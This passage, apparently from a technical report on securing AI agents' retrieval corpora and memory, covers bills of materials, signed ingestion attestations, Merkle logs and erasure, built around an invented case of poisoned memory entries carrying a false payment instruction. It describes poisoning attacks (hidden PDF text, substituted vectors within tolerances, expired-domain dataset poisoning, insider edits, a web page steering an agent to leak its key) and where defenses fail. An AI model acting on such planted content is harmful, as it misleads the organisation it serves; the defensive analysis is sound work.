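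A hash of the initial memory covers only the entries that a developer ships with a product. It would detect a bad entry that someone slipped in among them, but not m7 or m9, which the agent wrote in sessions 12 and 15. The hash would remain correct after those writes because the initial memory never changed. It could still give investigators a known starting point for tracing the later writes.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) describes a format that records how an agent's stores are set up instead of what they contain. The format has fields for retrieval sources and how far to trust them, the vector store, the type of memory, how long it keeps entries, and whether the system logs searches and memory writes. Other fields cover the agent's autonomy, its tools and the actions that need approval. The format refers to ordinary SBOMs for software packages and to AI bills of materials for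 details of models and their training.

Dutta and Moharir filled in the format for 13 open-source agents and compared the risks a reviewer could notice from each kind of record. Their format exposed 100% of the applicable risk categories, against 10.5% for a record like an ordinary SBOM and 20.9% for one like an AI bill of materials. These percentages mean little, because Dutta and Moharir chose the categories, decided which fields each one needed, and then built a format that contains those fields. Their second test has more practical value. They made 33 changes to the records, such as giving an agent a new tool, extending its memory or switching off its logging, and a simple comparison program identified all 33. The program could hardly miss them, since they were all to fields in the format, but a reviewer would want to know about such changes before an agent goes live. The program would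 not detect m9, because saving a note does not change the memory's settings.

In March 2026, Radanliev and colleagues proposed the *agentic AIBOM*, which tracks how software components change during a run. Three programs build the record. One lists the software before the run, another detects components that load during it, and the third assesses whether known flaws in those components matter in this setting. Radanliev and colleagues call the programs agents, but they follow fixed policies and don't learn. The system signs each part of the record and compares snapshots from before, during and after the run. If more than 2% of the expected components are missing or have the wrong hash, it escalates to a person.

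Its record covers software packages, language runtimes, containers and scripts, so it would list the program that manages the purchasing agent's memory but not the memory's contents. The approach could extend to memory by recording its state before and after each session, which could show that m9 was absent before session 15 and present afterwards. Without a link from m9 to its sources, such a record would narrow the search to one session, much as the version records in Anthropic's product do.

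### A record for the purchasing agent

None of these formats provides everything a checker would need, but combining them could produce a workable record. The record below, like the company, is invented. It shows both stores as of December 1, 2026.

| Field | Retrieval corpus | Agent memory |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Purchasing documents, release 14 | Purchasing agent memory, no version number |
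| Responsible for it | Legal department | Purchasing department |
| Size at that date | 1,000 documents | 200 entries |
| Sources | Contracts, manuals and policies from company departments | User conversations, tool results, web pages and the corpus |
| Fixed hash | 4be1…90c7, over the list of document hashes | None |
| Log root | None | a93f…17d2, at 09:00 UTC on December 1, 2026 |
| Live log | None | Log 7 on the company's log server, open to security staff and auditors |
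| Permitted writers | The ingestion software, after approval by the legal department | The purchasing agent's software |
| Embedding model | Name, version and hash of the model | Name, version and hash of the model |
| Retention rule | Keep each release for five years | Delete entries after 180 days; keep log records for five years |
| Verifier | Public key of the ingestion software | Public key of the log, and the program that checks it |

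The corpus changes only when the company issues a new release, so the record can identify it by a fixed hash. An attestation from the ingestion software can show how that release was produced. The memory changes whenever the agent writes to it, so the record gives a dated log root instead. That root still describes the log as it stood at 9 a.m. on December 1, however much the agent writes later. An auditor who reads the record in March can check the current log against it.

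An auditor can compare the list of permitted writers with the log. If the log contains a write signed by any other key, somebody has either broken the rule or failed to update the record. m9 passes this test because the purchasing agent's own software wrote it. The "sources" line is more useful here because it shows that web pages can influence the memory, although it doesn't identify which entries they influenced.

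The embedding model belongs in the record because it helps determine which entries the agent sees. If someone replaces the model, the same question can retrieve different entries even though the text is unchanged and its hashes still match. One reason to restrict who can read this line is that the original AgentPoison attack needed access to the embedding model to place its entries, and a public record would tell an attacker which model to obtain. CISA allows authors to limit access to an SBOM, as long as authorized readers can still get it.

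The retention rule needs separate periods for entries and log records. Anthropic's product may delete version records after 30 days. If log records were deleted as quickly, no one could use the log in March to prove anything about a root from December.

A company could write this record in CycloneDX today. CycloneDX has ordinary fields for the names, the corpus version and the fixed hash, and the company could add the log root, the permitted writers and the retention rule as properties. But another company might choose different names for the same properties, and then no tool could compare the two records. Ecma International encourages authors to register property names of general interest. Registering these names would fix the problem sooner than waiting for a new version of the standard.

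### The objection from constant change

The obvious objection to such a record is that it will be out of date almost as soon as the company issues it. If the purchasing agent saves ten entries a day and each one counts as an update, CISA's rule would call for 3,650 SBOMs a year, each correct for a couple of hours, and nobody would read them. An old SBOM could also be worse than none if readers take it as proof that the memory contains nothing new.

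CISA concedes part of this point for cloud software, which developers may update many times a day. It warns that sending an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. It suggests that an exact specification of the deployed software may make up for this, and that suppliers can offer snapshots through an API that customers query as needed. OWASP plans something similar with its Transparency Exchange API, which would let customers get answers to questions about a product without downloading the whole document.

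The sample record goes further by leaving out the memory's contents. It lists the memory's name, who may write to it and how to verify it, while the log tracks the entries. These fields change when someone reconfigures the system, which might happen a few times a year, so a company can reasonably issue a new record each time. Those changes also matter most to a reviewer, because adding a second agent to the permitted writers gives an attacker a new way in, while the 201st entry is usually another note about paper deliveries.

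This answers the objection as far as accuracy goes, but it makes the record depend on the log. A reader who can't open the log learns only that the memory exists and who looks after it, and has to take the rest on trust. CISA faces the same problem when one SBOM links to others, and accepts the links only if the recipient can access all the linked documents. The same condition should apply here, but it is harder to meet because an agent's memory may contain prices, names and things users said in confidence, which a supplier would be less willing to share than a list of software packages. For most outside readers, the practical solution would be for an auditor to read the log and sign a statement about it.

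The choice of whether to give a store a fixed hash should depend on how often the store changes, not on whether its developer calls it a corpus or a memory. A fixed hash would work badly for a corpus into which a company copies its shared drive every night, but could work for a memory that developers have set to read-only.

### Adoption and tools

Ordinary SBOMs are widely used. OWASP counts more than 300 tools that work with CycloneDX, covering over 20 programming languages. Radanliev and colleagues cite a rough estimate that about 27,000 organizations used Dependency-Track, a popular program for tracking flaws in listed components. The program's creator derived this from 202 million monthly requests to a database in 2022, assuming each organization made 250 requests per day.

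Tools for AI systems are newer and focus on models. In October 2026, SPDX announced Pitloom, a tool that writes bills of materials for Python programs and AI models by reading details from the model files. This works because the common model file formats are standardized. Agent memories have no common format from which a tool could read the permitted writers or the retention rule.

Even for models, people have to supply much of the information. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe a trial at a large multinational software company between June and September 2024. The SPDX fields could supply everything on the company's internal ethics and legal checklists, and 60% of the fields in its existing model cards (short documents that describe a model). But for models from other suppliers, automatic collection from websites and APIs could fill only 40% of the fields. One engineer they interviewed, who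 worked at a startup, said that other work there usually takes priority over documentation. Rajbahadur and colleagues had helped write the standard, but the 40% figure doesn't suggest that they were trying to make it look good.

The best available evidence on knowledge stores comes from Dutta and Moharir, who scored 13 agents from 0 to 100 on how well investigators could reconstruct an incident afterwards. The scores were based on what each agent logs, how long it keeps the logs, whether they resist tampering, and similar features. Coding agents scored highest, averaging 34.6, and agents built around retrieval scored lowest, averaging 21.0. The scores come from documented features of open-source projects, so a company that runs one of these agents may have added better logging. Dutta and Moharir also warn that their bill-of-materials format depends on accurate declarations. If a company declares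 that memory writes are logged, someone still has to check that the log exists.

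## Attesting how a retrieval corpus was built

An auditor can use the fixed hash in the purchasing agent's bill of materials to check that release 14 of the corpus hasn't changed since the company issued it. The hash doesn't show how 1,000 documents became searchable passages, or who could interfere along the way. Software companies address the same problem by attesting each step that turns source code into a program. Most of their tools also work for documents.

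### From a policy document to an index

A document goes through five steps before the agent can find it, and the company can hash and sign the result of each one.

| Step | What to hash | Who signs | Tampering this exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | The file as received, with its address and the time | The fetching software | Someone swaps the file after the download |
| Parsing | The extracted text, with the parser's version and settings | The ingestion software | Someone edits the text after extraction |
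| Splitting | The ordered list of chunks, with their size and overlap | The ingestion software | Someone adds, drops or reorders chunks |
| Embedding | Each vector together with its chunk, and the embedding model | The ingestion software | Someone changes a vector or swaps the model |
| Indexing | The finished index and the list of vectors in it | The ingestion software | Someone replaces the index or writes entries straight into it |

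Each attestation also needs the hash of the step's input. If the parser's input hash differs from the hash the fetching software recorded, somebody changed the file in between. Without these input hashes, five steps could all have valid signatures even if each one processed a different document.

The legal department reads a PDF on a screen, but the parser extracts everything in the file, including white text on a white background. Hashing doesn't fix this mismatch. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026), which describes a defense for government retrieval systems, lists an attack called PhantomText that hides text this way and succeeds 74.4% of the time. The attestation would correctly record that the parser extracted the hidden text. To catch it, the reviewer has to approve the extracted text as well as the PDF.

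### The tools borrowed from software

**in-toto** is a framework for attesting every step of a pipeline. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) notes that it lets a recipient check the sequence of steps as well as the final product. An in-toto statement has a *subject*, which is one or more artifacts identified by hash, and a *predicate*, which is the claim about them, such as which step and inputs produced them. The signature goes in an envelope around the statement. The pipeline's owner can also sign a layout that lists the expected steps and which key may sign each one, so a checker can detect a skipped step, such as the legal department's approval.

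**SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far to trust such claims. According to SLSA's *Build*, Level 1 only requires the build platform to generate a record of how it made the package. This record helps catch mistakes but is trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted platform signs the record, which exposes tampering after the build. Level 3 protects the build while it runs by preventing runs from influencing one another and keeping the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

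These SLSA levels are designed for software packages, but the Level 3 rule about keys may matter even more for a corpus, because parsers open files that strangers wrote. If the parser can reach the signing key, an attacker whose PDF exploits a flaw in the parser can sign anything. SLSA also has a source track, which covers how a revision was created before the build. The equivalent here would be the legal department's procedure for changing a policy.

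With Sigstore, signers don't have to guard a signing key for years. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, and signs the artifact. A public log records the signature. A checker can then see which account signed, but the company still has to decide which accounts may approve payment policies. A company that doesn't want to publish the names and dates of its internal documents can run a private copy of the service.

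SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a design from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. An issuer sends a signed statement to a transparency service, which checks it against a registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. Anyone with the statement and the receipt can confirm that the statement is in the log. The log makes it hard for a supplier to show a customer and an auditor different histories of the same document. Registration doesn't show that a statement is true, because the service only checks that it meets the policy.

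### A sample attestation

This invented attestation covers the company's policy to pay approved vendors within 30 days. That policy is half of the material behind m9, the false payment instruction. The attestation follows a simplified form of the in-toto layout and records parsing, splitting and embedding together.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | Payment policy, 6 chunks, hash 7d20…e41b; 6 vectors, hash c85a…03f6 |
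| Predicate type | Corpus ingestion, as defined by the company |
| Input | Payment policy, version 6, PDF, hash 19fe…a7c2 |
| Approval | Legal department's signed approval of the PDF and its extracted text, hash 52b0…8d19 |
| Step | Parser and its version; 800-token chunks with 400-token overlap; hash of the embedding model |
| Computing setup | 32-bit arithmetic, one chunk at a time, processor model, software versions |
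| Time | November 30, 2026, 22:10 UTC |
| Signer | Ingestion service, key 3 |

If an intruder changes "30 days" to "3 days" in a stored chunk, the chunk no longer matches its recorded hash. If an employee feeds in a different PDF, the input hash doesn't match that of the PDF the legal department approved. These checks work only if a program runs them before the agent uses the corpus. SLSA recommends a format for a verification summary, which a trusted checker signs so that others needn't repeat the checks.

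The computing setup looks like clutter, but an auditor who wants to repeat the embedding step may not get the same vectors without it.

### Repeating the work

Under controlled conditions, running the same program on the same file gives the same output. Wang and Tallent (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, ran three embedding models five times in each of eight configurations, and the vectors were identical across all five runs of each configuration. With fixed random seeds, several kinds of search index also returned identical results.

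Those runs kept the setup constant, which an outside auditor usually can't do. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the processor and on the batch size, which is how many texts the software handles at once. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) reports differences of about one part in ten million when the batch size changed in PyTorch, a common machine learning library. Differences that small are unnoticeable in most searches, but any difference gives a completely different hash.

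The most complete test comes from a pipeline for checking medical device documents. In Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, the software hashed the output of every stage for 337 PDFs from the US Food and Drug Administration. With one model of graphics processor and fixed settings, every hash matched across restarts, reordered documents, a second machine and a later day. Suzuki then changed one thing at a time:

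- On a different model of graphics processor, text that the parser read directly from PDFs still matched. But text recognition on scanned pages differed in 10 of 43 documents, and the vectors differed in all 337. The retrieved passages changed for 126 of 776 assessments.
- With text recognition left at its ordinary settings and 16 documents running at once, the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 scanned documents.
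- Elasticsearch, a popular search engine, gave different results for 3 of 33 queries after an identical rebuild of its default vector index.

Nobody outside Suzuki's company has repeated the work, but the differences depend on the step. Parsing and splitting ordinary text files gives identical results each time, so an auditor can rerun those steps and compare hashes. The auditor can reproduce the results for scans, vectors and approximate indexes only with the original hardware and settings. For a corpus of 1,000 documents, the company can drop the approximate index and compare each question with every chunk, as Suzuki's pipeline did, so it has one less thing to attest.

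Legitimate additions to a corpus also change search results. When Wang and Tallent added about 1,980 documents to an index of 7,920, roughly a fifth of each query's original top 50 results dropped out, although the rest kept their order. An investigator who wants to know what the agent saw in session 15 therefore needs the exact release of the corpus as well as the same software.

### A vector that doesn't match its text

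The agent's search compares vectors rather than the text that human reviewers read. Someone who can write to the index could leave an approved chunk's text unchanged but replace its vector, so that the chunk comes up for the wrong questions or never comes up.

Wanger's VectorPin protocol signs each vector together with a hash of its source text and the name of the embedding model, so any later change to the vector invalidates the signature. Wanger acknowledges that the protocol fails against someone who has the signing key or who attests a vector that is already malicious. In that case a checker has to recompute the vector from the text and accept small differences due to rounding.

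Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much such a tolerance gives away. Take a question whose correct chunk lies at an angle θ_g from it in vector space, while the nearest wrong chunk lies at a larger angle θ_c. The margin is

m = θ_c − θ_g.

If the checker accepts any stored vector whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least τ, an attacker can turn the wrong chunk's vector toward the question by up to α = arccos τ. The wrong chunk then ranks first if its new angle from the question, θ_c − α, is smaller than the correct chunk's angle, θ_g. This happens when the margin m = θ_c − θ_g is less than α. A company can therefore use its own corpus and past questions to calculate the share of questions that are vulnerable, without running an attack.

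Margins were small. The median was 5.2° for about 3,600 questions on Wikipedia passages with the embedding model BGE-M3, and 7.4° for about 3,300 questions with the smaller MiniLM.

| Tolerance τ | Angle | Questions exposed, BGE-M3 | Questions exposed, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

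Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose the realistic setting in the last row so that it would accept almost all of MiniLM's own vectors when a small device computes them with 8-bit numbers to save time.

The percentages overstate the practical danger at tight tolerances because they include every question for which some wrong chunk could rank first, even if that chunk is harmless or nearly identical to the right one. Getting a particular chunk retrieved is harder. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried to place one fixed, misleading note in the top three results. At a tolerance of 0.999, they succeeded for 2% of questions, and the share of correct answers fell only from 75% to 74%. At 0.904, they succeeded for 94% of questions, and the share of correct answers fell to 39%.

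Many vector databases compress vectors to save space, which makes tolerance checks much weaker. The most heavily compressed formats distort a vector by 23° to 47°, so a check loose enough to accept untampered vectors accepts nearly anything. In a test on 57,638 documents, all 60 tampered vectors passed such a check, and the attacker's document came first for a quarter of the targeted questions. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend compressing the recomputed vector and comparing the compressed codes exactly, except where a value lies almost on a rounding boundary. The checker then overwrites the stored codes with its own. This method accepted every untampered vector in their samples and blocked all 60 attacks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis work for a company that develops commercial software in this area, but they have released their code and data.

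A simpler remedy for the purchasing agent is to recompute all the vectors on a trusted machine and search with those. A laptop processor took 277 seconds to do this for the 57,638 documents with MiniLM. The company should still compare the two sets before discarding the old vectors, or it would repair the damage without learning that somebody had caused it.

Recomputing vectors can't replace the hash of the text. When Patil changed a tax deduction in a passage from $22,500 to $72,500, the old and new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99983. If an intruder changed the amount and left the old vector in place, the pair would pass a check that requires a similarity of at least 0.999, but the text would no longer match its hash.

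These checks are rare in practice. In May 2026, Wanger found no built-in check of vector integrity or provenance in seven widely used vector stores, though operators can add their own. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers and concluded that agent security research makes little use of mature signing and attestation methods.

### Pages that change after review

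A web page in a corpus may change between the time somebody reviews it and the time the software fetches it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how to exploit this. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses, and some of the domains on those lists had expired. Anyone who bought the domains could serve new content to everyone who downloaded the dataset later. The researchers calculated that they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large datasets for $60.

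Hashing each item when the curator reviews it stops an attacker from swapping in different content later, because the new content won't match the hash. But the check also rejects harmless changes, such as a new footer on a page. A company can avoid both problems by saving a copy of the page, reviewing the copy and adding only that copy to the corpus. The copy will go out of date, so someone has to review a new one from time to time.

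Carlini and colleagues described a second attack that hashing doesn't stop. Wikipedia's published snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before the snapshot reaches it. The bad text stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later, and a hash of that snapshot would certify the vandalized article. Waiting before including an edit in a snapshot would give volunteers time to undo it.

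The fetching software's signature also shows only what that software recorded, not what the vendor published. A secure web connection protects a page in transit with keys that both ends share, much like the message authentication codes described earlier, so it leaves no proof that a third party could check. A publisher's own signature would be better evidence, but few publishers provide one. Patil notes that the US Government Publishing Office signs the Federal Register, but most government documents have no such signature.

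### What signatures did in RAGShield

RAGShield is one of the few systems to attest documents for retrieval and measure the effect. Its original design checks each document's hash and signature before adding it to the corpus, and favors trusted sources during search. A separate layer checks new documents for contradictions with existing ones. Patil tested RAGShield on 500 passages and 200 questions.

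| Attacker | No defense | Signatures only | Contradiction checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Insider who also adds fake supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% |

Signatures stopped every attack by outsiders but had no effect on attacks by insiders. The contradiction checks alone did as well as the full system, so the signatures added no measurable benefit in this test. However, the attacks rarely worked even without a defense, which made it hard to compare the defenses.

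In a harder test, an insider replaced 20 existing documents with copies in which a single number had changed. The full system missed all of them because its contradiction checks examined only new documents, and the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time. Patil recommends recording the hash of every document at deployment and requiring a new attestation for any change. That would expose the edits unless the insider could also sign the new attestation.

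In a later version of the paper, Patil adds a program that extracts dollar amounts and percentages from each document and compares them with the same figures elsewhere in the corpus. It caught all 430 altered figures in a test on real tax documents. Three of the seven methods Patil tried for evading it worked, including writing a number out in words. The program needs another document that states the correct figure, and its patterns don't cover bank account numbers, so the company would have to add its own check to protect vendor payments.

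### One signature for the whole corpus

The company's bill of materials has only a single hash for the corpus, so the company must hand over all 1,000 document hashes to prove that one document belongs to release 14. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes instead signing the root of a Merkle tree, which uses the same pairwise hashing as a Merkle log. The company can then prove that a document is in the corpus by supplying only the neighboring hash at each level of the tree. This takes 10 hashes for 1,000 documents and 24 for the 15 million in Sharif's example, and it doesn't disclose the other documents.

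Sharif's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and it was due to expire on October 2, 2026. It covers training data and links the signed root to the model's weights, to its deployment and finally to each answer. The deployment record has no field for a retrieval corpus, so a signed answer would identify the model but not the documents attached to it. Adding a field for the root of release 14 would be a small change.

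The sample record also has a poison-screening field that gives the method, the date and the number of documents flagged, which is zero. A signature on that field proves only that the issuer reported finding no poisoned documents. It doesn't prove that the corpus has none, though a buyer may read it that way.

### Official advice

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. They advise organizations to track where data came from, sign the original version, and have whoever makes a later change sign the revision. They also recommend quantum-resistant signatures, which Sharif's draft leaves to a future version. For datasets collected from the web, they recommend attaching a hash to each item.

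The G7's 2026 guidance on AI bills of materials calls for each dataset's hash and origin, but not for an attestation of every ingestion step. A company that follows both documents would know who changed the payment policy and which version it holds, but could still miss a false vector or a hidden sentence that the parser extracted.

### Why a poisoned document keeps its attestation

The sample attestation records that a particular program made six chunks from a particular PDF. That record remains true, and its signature valid, even if the PDF contains a lie. The fake compliance policy in *The Misattribution Gap* could therefore have passed through all five steps with valid attestations. The attestations would still have helped afterwards by identifying the uploader, which was not possible with that system's store.

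Deciding what to let into the corpus is a separate job, and rules about authority have worked better at it than having a language model check the content. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested both on updates to a small corpus. Their rules required several editors to sign any change or deletion and checked that updates arrived in the right order. Together with other integrity checks, these rules stopped all 12 attacks that violated the update procedure. A language model that looked for contradictions did worse than chance at spotting changed facts, because it treated a near-copy with one altered fact as agreeing with the original. Twelve invented attacks are a small sample, and such rules can't stop editors who conspire or who are all fooled by the same document.

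Source vetting therefore has to establish who can approve information on each subject. The legal department can approve the rule that invoices are due in 30 days, but a bank account number should come from the vendor records, after someone has confirmed it by phoning the vendor. A second person should approve changes to anything that moves money. These checks would not have stopped m7, because the agent wrote it directly to memory, bypassing the ingestion pipeline.

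## Signing and logging every memory entry

The company can have software sign each memory entry as the agent saves it and record the write in a log, even though no ingestion pipeline attests these entries. An outsider can then check whether anyone has since altered, removed or reordered them. This takes more care than signing a corpus because the agent may write in any session, the company must sometimes delete entries, and the memory search may run on somebody else's computer.

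### One write, step by step

In session 15, the agent sends a save request for m9 to a memory service, the program that controls the database. The service collects the following fields into one record.

| Field | Value for m9 | What an attacker could do if the signature left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Store | Purchasing agent memory | Copy m9 and its signature into another agent's memory |
| Identifier and version | m9, version 1 | File the signed text under another entry's name |
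| Hash of the text and its vector | 83d1…f20a | Change the payment rule, or when a search finds it |
| Operation | Create | Pass off one kind of change as another |
| Writer and session | Purchasing agent, session 15 | Blame a different session |
| Time and a random number used once | December 1, 2026, 08:42 UTC | Submit the same write again later |
| Hash of the previous log record | c5e7…1b94 | Remove or reorder records |
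| Signing key | Key 3 | Make a verifier use a key that was not valid then |

The service turns this record into a string of bytes and signs it. It then saves the entry and its log record in a single database transaction, so a crash can't leave one without the other. Whenever a search returns m9, the service rebuilds the same bytes from the database and checks the signature before the text reaches the prompt.

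The encoding must never produce the same bytes for two different records. If the service just joined the identifier to the text, entry "m1" with the text "2 invoices are overdue" would give the same bytes as entry "m12" with the text " invoices are overdue", and a signature on the first would also be valid for the second. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026), which signs changes to an agent's memory, avoids this by putting the length of the company's name before the name and giving every other field a fixed width. Each kind of record also starts with its own label, so a signature on one kind isn't valid for another. Programs may represent the same decimal differently, so MutMem converts decimals to whole numbers of thousandths before signing them.

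A small programming mistake can make a log insecure even when its mathematics is sound. *The Agent Record* (2026), an individual's Internet-Draft and not an IETF standard, describes a log for AI agents that was already in use. Its reference program accepted forged proofs for logs with a stated size of more than 2³² entries, because an operation in the programming language kept only the lowest 32 bits of the number. An attacker could exploit this with a much shorter log by overstating its size.

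### Who holds the key

The memory service should keep the signing key out of reach of the model and its tools. An agent that can read files might read the key file, and instructions on a malicious web page could lead it to post the key somewhere. MutMem also lets only a system identity called the housekeeper sign changes to an entry's search ranking, and the database checks the signature before accepting the change.

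A verifier also needs to know who controls the signing key. The IETF draft requires each log to disclose this, because a signature from a key that the platform holds shows only that the platform signed, even if it bears the agent's name.

The company could use a message authentication code instead of a signature. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends this for sensitive memories. The software computes a code when it writes an entry and checks it on every read. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of such codes on logs of ten entries. The check caught all 500 of the attacker's attempts to change a field, remove a middle entry, swap two entries, or forge codes in one of two ways. Since the attacker didn't have the key, the result mainly shows that the program has no obvious bugs.

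Shared keys cause two problems that signatures avoid:

- **Outside verification.** An auditor needs the secret key to check a code, and could use it to forge entries. If the company and the vendor later dispute what m9 said, a valid code settles nothing, because the company could have produced it at any time. With a signature, the auditor needs only the public key.
- **Key rotation.** When the company replaces a shared key, it must keep the old one secret for as long as it wants to check old entries, because anyone who steals it can forge them. With signatures, the company can destroy the old private key and publish the old public key.

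Verifiers still need to know which key was valid at the time of each signature. MutMem divides time into signer epochs and checks each signature against the key for its epoch. The IETF draft requires the log to record every key change. It also forbids restoring an agent's identity after it loses all its keys, unless the log already named someone authorized to do so.

A company can use both methods, with fast codes for its own checks on each read and a public-key signature on the log root that everyone else can check.

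### How a Merkle log works

The usual design comes from RFC 6962, a 2013 specification for public logs of website certificates. MutMem and the IETF draft both use its tree. Take a log with just four writes, for m6 to m9, where H is the hash function and m9 stands for the signed record of that write:

```
                 root = H(1, e, f)
                /                 \
        e = H(1, a, b)       f = H(1, c, d)
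         /        \           /        \
   a=H(0,m6)  b=H(0,m7)  c=H(0,m8)  d=H(0,m9)
```

The 0 and the 1 mark whether the software is hashing an entry or a pair of hashes. Without them, an attacker could join the two hashes a and b and present the result as an entry someone had written.

An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that m9 is there, the service gives the auditor m9's record and position, along with the hashes c and e. The auditor computes d from the record, f from c and d, and the root from e and f. If the result equals the signed root, m9 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one 32-byte hash to the proof.

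| Entries in the log | Hashes in an inclusion proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 64 bytes |
| 200 | At most 8 | 256 bytes |
| 1,024 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 640 bytes |

A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the agent writes m10 and m11. The service hashes them as a pair to get g, and the new root is H(1, old root, g). An auditor who kept the old root needs only g to check the new one. If somebody had changed m7 in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would no longer hash to the old root, and no value of g would let the auditor compute the new root from the old one. Other log sizes need a few more hashes, but the proof stays about as short as an inclusion proof.

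A simpler design is a chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before. It also exposes changes, but an auditor has to read every record from m9 onward to connect it to the latest hash. Neither structure alone reveals that someone has cut off the end of the log, because the remaining records still form a valid log. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes checkpoints that record the log's length, so a log shorter than the length in a saved checkpoint fails the check. Entries written after the last checkpoint can still be removed without detection, and in that design those entries cover one round of the agent's work.

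The system in the IETF draft signs a root every five minutes. The draft also recommends giving the writer a signed receipt immediately. If the log accepts m14 but never includes it, the receipt is evidence of the omission.

### Deletion and the duty to erase

Removing a record from an append-only log breaks the log's proofs, so the service deletes m7 by adding a deletion marker, a new signed record stating that m7 is no longer valid. AWS describes a similar practice in its agent memory product, which marks outdated entries as invalid but keeps them so that investigators can reconstruct the changes.

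The inclusion proof for m7 still verifies after the deletion, because it shows only that somebody once wrote the entry. To check what the memory contains now, a verifier needs a second tree that covers only current entries. If that tree orders entries by identifier, the service can also prove that m7 is absent by showing that m6 and m8 are adjacent in it.

A permanent log of memory entries conflicts with privacy law when the entries contain personal data. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. If the log stores the text of each entry, its operator can't comply when that right applies without deleting part of the log.

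One solution is to log only hashes of an agent's memory, as the IETF draft does. A company can then erase an entry while its hash stays in the tree, and every other proof still works. The company in the purchasing example needs this anyway, because it deletes entries after 180 days but keeps log records for five years.

A plain hash can still reveal short or predictable text. If a memory consists of a standard phrase and a ten-digit phone number, someone with the hash can try all ten billion numbers. The service should therefore mix a long random value (a salt) into each hash and erase the salt along with the entry. SAIHM (2026), another Internet-Draft, describes encrypting each memory separately so that destroying its key erases it. Destroying the key also makes copies of the memory in old backups unreadable. Neither method settles the legal question of whether the leftover hash still counts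 as personal data.

Erasing an entry's text weakens security, because nobody can then check what the agent read. Erasure can also be incomplete. If the agent copied a customer's address from an entry into a summary, erasing the entry leaves the address in the summary.

MutMem, at the other extreme, forbids ordinary deletion, and the only way to destroy anything is to purge the whole store. That preserves evidence of attacks, but it is impractical for a European company, which would have to erase its agent's entire memory whenever one customer asked to have their data deleted.

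### Authorized changes in MutMem

Saidi, an independent researcher, designed MutMem for a problem that signing an entry's text doesn't solve. Many memory systems give each entry a weight that affects how often searches return it, and adjust that weight as the entry proves useful or not. An intruder could raise the weight of m9 without changing its text. If the database stores only the latest weight, nobody can later distinguish that edit from normal learning.

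In MutMem, weights range from 0.1 to 3.0. Each reported outcome r counts as +1 or −1, and the system updates a weight w to

w′ = w · exp(η tanh(Σr)),

cut off at the ends of the range, with η = 0.2 by default. For an entry with weight 1.000, a first good outcome raises the weight to 1.165. Old outcomes never expire, and because the weight can't fall below 0.1, bad outcomes never amount to deletion.

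For each change, the housekeeper first signs a record that explains it and links to the entry's earlier history. Call the hash of this record μ. The housekeeper then signs

t = H(label ‖ length of c ‖ c ‖ m ‖ q_old ‖ q_new ‖ μ),

where ‖ means joining one field to the next, c is the company, m is the entry's identifier, and q_old and q_new are the weights in thousandths. Copying the signature to another company, entry or pair of weights changes t, so the signature no longer matches.

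The database also requires each change to start from the current weight and allows each change only one successor. Without this rule against forks, two signed changes could share a predecessor, which would give the entry two valid histories and let an attacker choose which one to show.

In tests, MutMem rejected seven kinds of unauthorized change, including forks and signatures reused from another company. When Saidi tampered with the database directly, the verifier caught all four kinds of tampering. Across 20 signed changes, the median time was 4.865 milliseconds, and each change used an average of 966 bytes, not counting indexes. Ten changes a day would add about 3.5 megabytes a year. The time covers the whole database transaction on one machine, and Saidi didn't time an unsigned version, so the share due to cryptography is unknown. Five milliseconds is negligible for an agent that waits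 seconds for a language model.

The first version of MutMem had no complete specification that would let a reviewer check the evidence without trusting the database it came from. *MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026), published a month later in September, provides one. It defines the exact bytes of 18 kinds of record and a fixed list of reasons why a check can fail. Two verifiers, one in JavaScript and one in Python, returned the same verdict for the same reason in all 72 test cases. They share no code, but both come from Saidi's project, and no outside team has repeated the experiments. The second version includes no new speed measurements.

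Saidi acknowledges that MutMem "does not prove that remembered content is true". It also doesn't prevent denial of service, recover from a stolen signing key, or stop a database administrator from changing or destroying records. It can only make the changes detectable, provided the verifier has a trusted copy of the public key.

### When only the memory survives

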